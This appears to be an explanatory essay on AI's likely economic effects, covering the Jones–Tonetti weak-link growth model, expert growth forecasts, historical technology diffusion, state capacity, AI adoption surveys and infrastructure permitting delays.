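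1/*Y*ᵏ = *a*/*A*ᵏ + *b*/*B*ᵏ

In a competitive economy, the first term on the right divided by the left-hand side equals the share of GDP that goes to *A*. Call that share *s*. As *A* becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero, so the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − *s* of what it was. Solving for *Y* shows that output grows by a factor of:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Software free (*s* = 2%) | A third of GDP free | Half of GDP free | 95% of GDP free |
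|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 5.1 times | 16 times | 160,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*), the same rule as for the 10-year project. Below 0.5, one scarce task limits output even more than one slow step limits a schedule.

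Charles Jones gives an illustration in which replacing all cognitive labour, taken as 50 percent of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject. That figure matches the formula at σ = 0.2. The same change would double GDP at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 16 at σ = 0.8. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calculates that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. This example seems to use a different σ, since the gain is 2 percent at σ = 0.5 but only half a percent at 0.2.

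Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their baseline. Most of the studies they cite on how easily machines replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than these estimates because the estimates include the effect of firms handing new tasks over to machines. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. If abundant computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen. This is reasonable evidence about past computers, which could do only a narrow range of tasks.

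The formula also leaves out people moving to other work, which matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of other work fixed, so people whose tasks become free do nothing else. If they could do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.2, making half of all work free would then multiply output by 2.4 rather than 1.19. The higher figure is too generous, since an accountant can't immediately work as an electrician, and new electricians also need tools and vans. But many people would retrain over a decade, so 19 percent is better read as the effect before anyone changes jobs than as a limit on what AI could add.

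### What does past automation suggest?

Jones and Tonetti then used American history to estimate how automation affects growth. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They combined these estimates with official data on productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. They concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

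They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better looms and adding machines would have made some things very cheap, but the tasks that still needed a person would have held the economy back. If this is right, growth depends more on how many tasks machines can do than on how well they do them. An AI that went from excellent to superhuman at mathematics would add less than one that became merely competent at the jobs now slowing everything else down.

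The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It drops to 57 percent when σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the researchers give no figure for lost growth in that case. They relied on only one AI system's judgement of what machines could do in 1950, and they plan to repeat the exercise.

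Their simulations add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research allows more automation. In the March 2026 draft, if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and then becomes explosive, with income reaching infinity around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being useful at that point. Shortages of land and energy, which Fukuyama stresses, would matter long before then.

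These numbers have changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19 percent above its old trend, a figure unrelated to the 19 percent for cognitive labour. By March they had lowered this to 13 percent. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says this happens in 2040 and reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper now uses a σ of 0.2.

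The long-run prediction is even less settled. The researchers summarise the strength of the feedback loop in one number. Growth explodes if the number is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. In the March draft it was 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the fast scenario, but in the January draft it was above 1 even for the historical pattern. With the March figure, growth under the historical pattern would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though this would take a very long time. In both drafts, the next few decades look fairly ordinary under the historical pattern.

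### Half a percentage point

Cowen, who cites both Baumol's cost disease and the O-ring model, told Dwarkesh Patel in early 2025 that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. People would barely notice this in any one year, but after 40 years a country would be about 22 percent richer than without it.

Other forecasters reach a similar number. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in each group was annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with the 2 percent typical of medium-run government and private forecasts. The experts expect around 4 percent if AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Daron Acemoglu is far more sceptical. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026)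 cites his estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over a decade.

Many of these forecasts probably rely on the same piece of history. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Computers now have roughly 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, but as Jones observes, nobody is 100 million times more productive. One reading is that AI won't raise the growth rate either. Jones also offers a less obvious reading: growth would have slowed without these inventions, so AI may keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. We can't learn much from either reading about a technology that can eventually do nearly every task, because none of the earlier technologies could.

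GDP may also miss what people value most. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more than any effect on growth. A cheap cure might reduce measured spending on health care.

### Can anyone get rid of the weak links?

Weak links can be improved. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves productivity across all tasks, so researchers can't concentrate on whichever task is holding things up. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have a strong incentive to focus research on that task. If phase 2 trials were delaying hundreds of promising drugs, a better way to run them would be very valuable. This is a good objection when nobody knows how to do a task faster, but it has less force when the task is slow because someone with a veto prefers it that way.

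Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. The human workforce grows slowly, but a company that wants more AI workers can pay for more computers. Cheaper AI matters here as well as smarter AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency improvements to population growth because they let the same computers run more automated researchers. But it also finds that tasks only humans can do slow research down unless their share shrinks fast enough. If it doesn't, those tasks account for a growing share of the cost of each discovery, an example of Baumol's cost disease.

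Companies can also redesign the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on the O-ring model and finds that the gains from AI depend on the order of tasks as well as on how many AI can do. Suppose AI can do three of a job's six steps. If it does the last three, a person hands the work over once, but if it does every second step, there are five handovers, and somebody may have to explain or check the work at each one. Rearranging the steps can therefore save time even if AI gets no better at any of them. People may also do the slow steps with AI. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out because it assigns each task to whichever of the two is cheaper. An electrician who can photograph a fuse box and get an instant diagnosis still does the wiring, but finishes more houses in a week.

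The boldest reply is that AI and machines will eventually do everything, leaving no human weak link. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why this could change growth drastically. In an ordinary economy, more output doesn't quickly produce more workers, but if AI can do people's jobs, the economy can spend its output on building more AI workers, who produce more output. They also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so doubling all the workers and machines more than doubles output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, describes the same mechanism as capital that replicates itself.

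Erdil and Besiroglu find growth at about ten times today's rate plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident that it will happen. The questions they leave open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth can come sooner and with less automation. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. This happens because advances in one research field help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition explains much of the difference from Jones and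 Tonetti, whose fast scenario takes about 40 years to reach explosive growth because the last human tasks disappear so gradually.

### Which assumption decides the matter?

Jones and Tonetti ran each of their scenarios with three endings. In one, machines eventually take over every task, and growth explodes. In another, people must always do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work. The elasticity, σ, is 0.3 in both, so the long-run outcome depends on whether any essential tasks must stay at human speed forever. The elasticity determines how much those tasks reduce output in the meantime.

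Bayesian Investor similarly expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because general-purpose robots will have removed the human weak links by then. On this view, σ stops mattering for human labour once machines can do all of it, and limits such as energy constrain growth instead.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that checking the machines' work might remain a human task even then. It argues that if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, essential human oversight, will still hold back growth. How much it does so again depends on σ. If oversight accounted for 1 percent of GDP before the rest became free, output would rise about threefold at σ = 0.2 and a hundredfold at σ = 0.5. People could check only a sample of the work, or let one AI check another, if they accepted the risk.

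Consent is harder to automate than checking because it matters who gives it. An AI might write a better decision on a building permit than any official, but the builder needs a decision from whoever has legal authority. Jones and Tonetti include negotiating a delicate business deal among the tasks that people may go on doing for decades. AI could plausibly take over the negotiating much sooner, but the owner would still have to agree to sell. Machines could therefore be capable of every task in the economists' sense and still need a person's consent, unless people chose to give them that power too.

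How much such a wait would hold back the whole depends on what people can use instead. Within a single project, there is often no substitute. A water system with excellent software but no pipes delivers no water, so σ is close to zero. Across a whole economy, people have more choice. If permits delay new hospitals, patients can get more of their care at home, and investors can put their money into products that need no permit. An economy can therefore grow quickly while some of its most important projects remain stuck. Knowing that growth had risen by half a point, or even tenfold, would not help much in predicting when Hyderabad's residents would have running water all day.

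## How fast have technologies and institutions changed, and is AI different so far?

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will keep roughly to the historical pace and transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which brought large changes over a long time.

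### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion is their spread into everyday use. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, creating the next version of a language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

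They see a speed limit at each stage. Inventors need hardware and tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Products need practice in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to practise on public roads, where developers could not safely put thousands of bad drivers. Diffusion has to wait for people to change their habits, organisations to rearrange their work, and sometimes legislatures to change the law.

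Technologies spread most slowly where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

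Of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the limit on invention has mattered least since they wrote, because models have improved very quickly. But their argument doesn't depend on it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better systems would not remove them. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

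They also call their thesis "almost tautological". That fairly describes the claim that a new capability changes nothing until people use it. The claim that adoption takes decades is much stronger and depends on whether AI will resemble earlier technologies.

### Why did electric motors do so little at first?

Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. At the turn of the century, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, and they reached half roughly two decades later. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

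In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

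The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

Part of the delay arose because engineers had to discover good layouts by trial and error. A much cleverer planner might have designed the factory of 1925 in 1890. But even with that design, an owner with a sound steam-era building would often have been right to keep using it until it wore out. Electricity was also expensive until the power companies grew.

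AI is easier to start using because most offices already own the computers it runs on, so they have less equipment to scrap. But their approval routines, job descriptions and filing systems are designed for a person to read every document. If people agree to change these, they can do it faster than they could replace a mill.

### Do new technologies arrive faster now?

Factory electrification is one case, and Narayanan and Kapoor might have picked it because it was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers a much broader sample of 15 technologies and 166 countries, and reports that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) reports an average of 42 years for 25 technologies and 139 countries.

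Both studies infer these dates from the shape of growth curves. If we plot the number of telephone lines relative to GDP, most countries' curves have a similar shape. A country's curve lies further to the right if telephones arrived later, and lower if the country used them less after they arrived. Comin and Mestieri could therefore estimate the adoption lag separately from the intensity of use.

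Adoption lags have shortened a lot. Comin and Hobijn estimated an average lag of more than a century for steam and motor ships but around 15 years for personal computers. The lags shrank most in poor countries, which now get new technologies much sooner after rich countries do.

Newer technologies have reached poor countries sooner, but those countries have not caught up with rich ones. Non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and Comin and Mestieri found a wider gap for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. They estimate that differences in arrival and use together explain about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

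These samples contain only major technologies that eventually spread, so they leave out good inventions that never did. They also measure when a technology first reached a country, which can be long before most people there use it. A new AI model is now available in much of the world on the day of its release, so by this measure its adoption lag is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate availability from use, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". If AI follows the pattern of the last two centuries, differences in how much people use it will matter far more than differences in when they get it.

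### How long would a weak state take to become a capable one?

Governments seem to improve even more slowly than technologies spread. In *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016) tried to measure state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. They begin with an experiment in which other economists sent ten letters with false addresses to each of 159 countries, all of which had signed a convention to return such letters within 30 days. Within 90 days, all ten letters had come back from Finland, Norway and Uruguay, and none had come back from 25 other countries. The policy was the same everywhere, so it cannot explain the difference.

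Andrews and colleagues then combined three sets of ratings, of matters such as corruption, the rule of law and public services, into a score from 0 to 10. Somalia is typically at the bottom and Singapore at the top. They call a state's capability strong if it scores above 6.5, which is slightly higher than Uruguay's score. Only 8 of 102 developing countries scored above 6.5.

They estimated how long the others would need by dividing each country's distance from 6.5 by its average yearly change since 1996. Bangladesh scored 3.26 in 2012 and was gaining about 0.013 points a year, so it would need 244 years. Indonesia would need 68 years and Uganda 6,001. The score was falling in 70 of the 102 countries, including India and China, so by this calculation they would never reach 6.5.

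Andrews and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts, and there are good reasons for that caution. The yearly changes are so small that slight differences greatly alter the result. If Bangladesh were gaining 0.03 points a year instead of 0.013, it would need 108 years, and if it were losing 0.001, it would never get there. One of the ratings is relative, so a country can lose points simply because others improved. The two ratings behind the growth figures also agree only moderately about which countries are improving, with a correlation of 0.55. And 16 years of data is a short period to extrapolate over several centuries.

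A national average may reveal little about a particular service. China's score fell slightly between 1996 and 2012, while the country was extending tap water to nearly all of its city dwellers. Andrews and colleagues make a similar point about India, which put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 but struggled to run schools and clinics.

Their best evidence for slowness is countries' average growth since independence, which doesn't depend on the recent trend. Guatemala has been independent since 1839 and scored 3.43 in 2012. If it started at 2.5, about the lowest score at which a state functions at all, it has gained an average of only 0.005 points a year. Even at 0.032 points a year, the 90th percentile of recent growth, a country would need 78 years to go from 4 to 6.5. Doing so in 20 years would require growth about four times as fast.

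In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) argue that weak governments often copy the outward forms of successful ones, such as laws and organisation charts, without acquiring the ability to do the work. Donors then give these fragile organisations more work than they can handle. AI makes this imitation easier because it can produce an impressive strategy or procurement code with little effort. But a government that used AI to sort and return the post would gain some of the ability it lacked.

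### How many people and firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to more than two thirds, mainly because researchers count different things. The best continuous record comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, explains that until November 2025 the question covered only the production of goods and services. The Bureau then widened it to any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent because of the new wording rather than sudden growth.

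Two people outside the Census Bureau have followed the new series into the autumn. One is a healthcare data consultant, in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the other is the programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Most firms are tiny, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals.

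Beyond the Census, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), discusses payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

| Who counts as an adopter | When | Share | Source |
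|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% | Tabarrok |
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| The same, all firms weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
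| US individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Ramp's US customers who paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |

The number of people who use AI doesn't measure how much they use it. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours in August 2024, raising labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Those figures imply that AI made the assisted hours about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, using AI for 1.5 hours a week would raise productivity by a little under 1 percent.

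This calculation works better for chatbots than for agents. If someone spends five minutes giving an agent a task that runs all night, it counts as five minutes of use, though the agent may have done a week's work. Hours of use will therefore become a worse measure of how much work AI does as people delegate more.

Firms report only small effects from AI so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of firms in the Census survey from winter 2025–26 reported no effect on employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is the same as Tyler Cowen's estimate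 for growth.

Early productivity figures may also understate the benefit. Firms that reorganise around a new technology spend time and money on training and new procedures, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and later rises. American factories may have followed a similar pattern. But weak early productivity doesn't prove that a rise is coming, because productivity would also be weak if the technology were disappointing.

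Governments have also started to use AI, though the evidence is older and harder to compare. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, nearly double the number in 2023, and uses of generative AI grew from 32 to 282. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 percent of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. About 9 percent of British firms used AI that year. However, most firms are small and these public bodies were not, and large organisations are more likely to have at least one use for any given technology. The figures don't support the common assumption that government was far behind business in trying AI, though they don't show that it was ahead either.

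### What happens where everyone wants to use it?

OpenAI has money, computers and technical staff, and few people there need persuading that AI is useful. If habit and reluctance were the only obstacles, its agents should be doing nearly everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

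The average hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. So AI may seem slow to spread elsewhere partly because it isn't yet good enough at particular jobs.

A doubling in seven months is also very fast compared with anything in the history of electrification. But even if these tasks made up all of the company's research and nobody had to check the results, a 46 percent success rate would still leave 54 percent of the work, so the research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. In practice, people have to find the failures, which may be in work that the rest of the research depends on.

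### Replacing the world's encryption

Organisations can be slow even when they know the solution and hardly anyone objects to it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind much of the encryption that protects banking, email and government secrets. The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In 2022 the White House set a goal of moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption as far as feasible by 2035, and in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also set 2035 as its target for completing the move.

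Cryptographers spent much of the time before 2024 working out what to do, including years trying to break the candidate algorithms. That testing was needed. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. AI can speed up this kind of search because it can try many attacks at once, and the work doesn't depend on slow physical processes such as construction.

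Parts of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption have moved at very different speeds. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled was already encrypted this way. This took about a year and a half, because a few browser makers and server companies turned it on by default, so users didn't have to do anything. But there had been little change to the digital certificates that prove a website's identity, which browsers, certificate issuers and website operators have to change together.

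Older equipment is harder still. Many organisations don't know where they use the vulnerable encryption methods, and some payment terminals, industrial controllers and satellites can't run the new ones. AI agents could search millions of lines of code for old encryption and write replacements, which would save a lot of administrative work. Organisations would still have to test the new code on systems that can't be switched off, get it certified, and replace the hardware.

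An AI that did all the searching and rewriting might cut years from the migration at a bank that runs mostly on software. It would save much less time at an electricity company with thousands of old controllers in remote substations.

### Can AI install itself?

Critics of the "normal technology" view argue that how long electricity took to spread is useless for predicting how long AI will take. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI can read a company's records, write the software that connects it to old systems, suggest a better way to divide up the work, and teach the staff.

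Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the AI tools of the time needed a lot of work to fit into a business, but that an AI "drop-in remote worker" could join one much as a new employee does. Companies might then skip most of the slow adaptation, and the economic effect could come suddenly. Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models still can't do. He reasoned that firms hire people all the time without reorganizing, and that a true digital worker would be easier to bring in than a person because it could read all of the company's files within minutes.

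The comparison with hiring is a good one because it explains why AI might not need anything like the new factories of the 1920s. But a company also gives a new employee passwords, a budget and a manager who answers for mistakes, under laws that have long dealt with employees. An AI can draft the request for access to patient records, but a hospital's lawyers can still say no. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have such obstacles in mind when they mock the hope that AGI will be an alchemist's solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves "only pure, undiluted progress".

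One small case supports the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided automatically when to think, and use rose dramatically. This is an example of the work of building good products, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it also shows software removing a step that people had not bothered to take. The step was easy to remove because it took users little effort and nobody else had to approve it.

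The Census figures show no jump so far. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months, and if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach half around the end of 2029. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5 to 50 percent of factory power. This comparison makes AI adoption look further along than it is, because a firm counts as an AI user if it used a chatbot once in two weeks, while the electrical figures measure motors' share of factory power.

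If AI were making its own adoption much easier, more firms would end up using it than had expected to, but recent expectations have closely matched actual use. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison described by TechInformed, just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found an equally close match for the first half of 2025. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent.

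None of this rules out a jump later. The most capable agents are only months old, so surveys that ended in early October 2026 provide little evidence about them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 of "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone on some kinds of task for very long periods. The Census data also can't distinguish a firm that has handed its accounts to agents from one that uses AI to tidy up emails, so a rapid change inside firms that already count as users would not appear in the main figure.

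Both sides can also explain away evidence against them. When adoption is slow, Patel can blame missing abilities, and when it is fast, Narayanan and Kapoor can credit better products. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI is like past technologies. This seems right, since electricity and a very different technology could look the same in their first few years. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare organisations that have the same AI but different rules about using it. OpenAI's uneven results fit Patel's explanation, because agents there fail at particular tasks although everyone wants them to succeed. The executives' hour and a half a week fits either explanation, since the survey doesn't show whether the tools were too weak or the executives were too reluctant to change their habits.

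Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, while the bank it targets may need months to approve the same model for defence. If banks lose enough money because of that gap, they will have a strong reason to shorten their approvals, and some of the delays in the adoption figures may turn out to have been avoidable.

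## How long does infrastructure take to build, and can AI shorten it?

Buildings, power lines and power stations change more slowly than software because they need land, permits and heavy equipment. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that AI might therefore change daily life but do little for productivity. He thinks computers, the internet and smartphones have already done the same.

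Dourado describes obstacles to growth in four large sectors. Housing in big cities is expensive mainly because of land-use rules. Developers of solar farms, mines and pipelines can expect years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed letting cargo trains run with one fewer crew member. In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, in his view, because the industry works badly. Digital technology removed none of these obstacles, and he doubts that AI will. He expects growth to stay slow "no matter how good AI models get" unless people do the political work of changing the rules.

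The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay that draws on Dourado's, puts the four sectors at more than a third of American GDP. Sectors that large can greatly limit the economy's gains from AI without preventing them. If everything else became free and these sectors didn't improve at all, output would triple if σ is 0.5 and rise by about a third if σ is 0.2, by the formula from Jones and Tonetti's model. Either would be a one-time gain.

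The US government has since begun to remove one of Dourado's obstacles, the ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. A few months earlier, the company Boom had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. The decision was political, as Dourado would expect, but engineering had weakened the main argument for the ban.

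### How long do permits and power lines take?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91 percent were "categorical exclusions", which agencies complete in days or weeks. Large projects are more likely to need an environmental impact statement, the fullest kind of review. The 91 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much construction the law delays, since one long power line can matter more than hundreds of small projects that receive exclusions.

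Full environmental reviews that agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). These figures include pauses in the work, because agencies don't consistently record them. After publishing a review, an agency generally has to wait 30 days before announcing its decision. The median wait was 2.8 months, so something other than the study or the legal minimum was delaying decisions.

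Governments can change these times quickly when they want to. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists 195 new exclusions and an emergency procedure that can approve some energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) attributes the progress to two court decisions, one of which limited the scope of reviews. But *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) found that wind and solar projects had not benefited. Even if AI could write the whole analysis in an afternoon, that would do little to speed up a wind farm that officials don't want to approve.

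It is also unclear how much faster permitting has become overall. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* describes one review that took 14 days, but cites the lawyer Ted Boling as saying the government had not released enough solid data to judge the whole process. A 14-day review could mean that the usual review takes far longer than the analysis requires, or that the faster one leaves a lot out.

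In 2007, California's transport department, Caltrans, took over federal reviews of its own road projects. The median time to complete a mid-level review fell from 54 months to 40. The projects before and after the change weren't the same, but the drop suggests that involving fewer agencies can save about a year.

A new power station also has to apply for a connection to the grid. The grid operator studies whether existing lines can carry the extra power and who should pay for any upgrades. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found in *Queued Up* that the time from request to operation rose from 22 months in 2008 to 36 in 2015 and 55 in 2024. The American Public Power Association reports that this wait exceeded five years in 2025, and that reaching a signed connection agreement alone took well over three years. The trade association Advanced Energy United (2026) gives a median of 60 months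 in 2025, up from 20 in 2005.

By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating. When one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for others behind it in the queue. Grid operators are starting to use AI for these studies, which seems a very good use for it because so much of the work is calculation. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026. But new rules had taken effect in 2024, and developers withdrew a record amount of capacity in 2025, so AI may have contributed little to the improvement so far.

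New grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 5 for a wind or solar project, according to the IEA's *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*. The Niskanen Center's *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting data from 2010 to 2020* found that federal permits alone took an average of 4.3 years for power lines in the United States, with a range of 1 to 11.

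Choosing a different route doesn't necessarily get a transmission line built faster. *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* (Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues, 2024) describes one line that runs mainly through private farmland and another whose developers chose public and tribal land to avoid fights with private owners. The second line faced federal scrutiny and lawsuits over endangered species, and both took roughly 15 years to reach construction. A third line, in Maine, had every permit by 2021, four years after Massachusetts asked for proposals. Maine's voters then voted 60 to 40 to stop it, and construction didn't resume until 2023, after the state's highest court ruled the vote unconstitutional.

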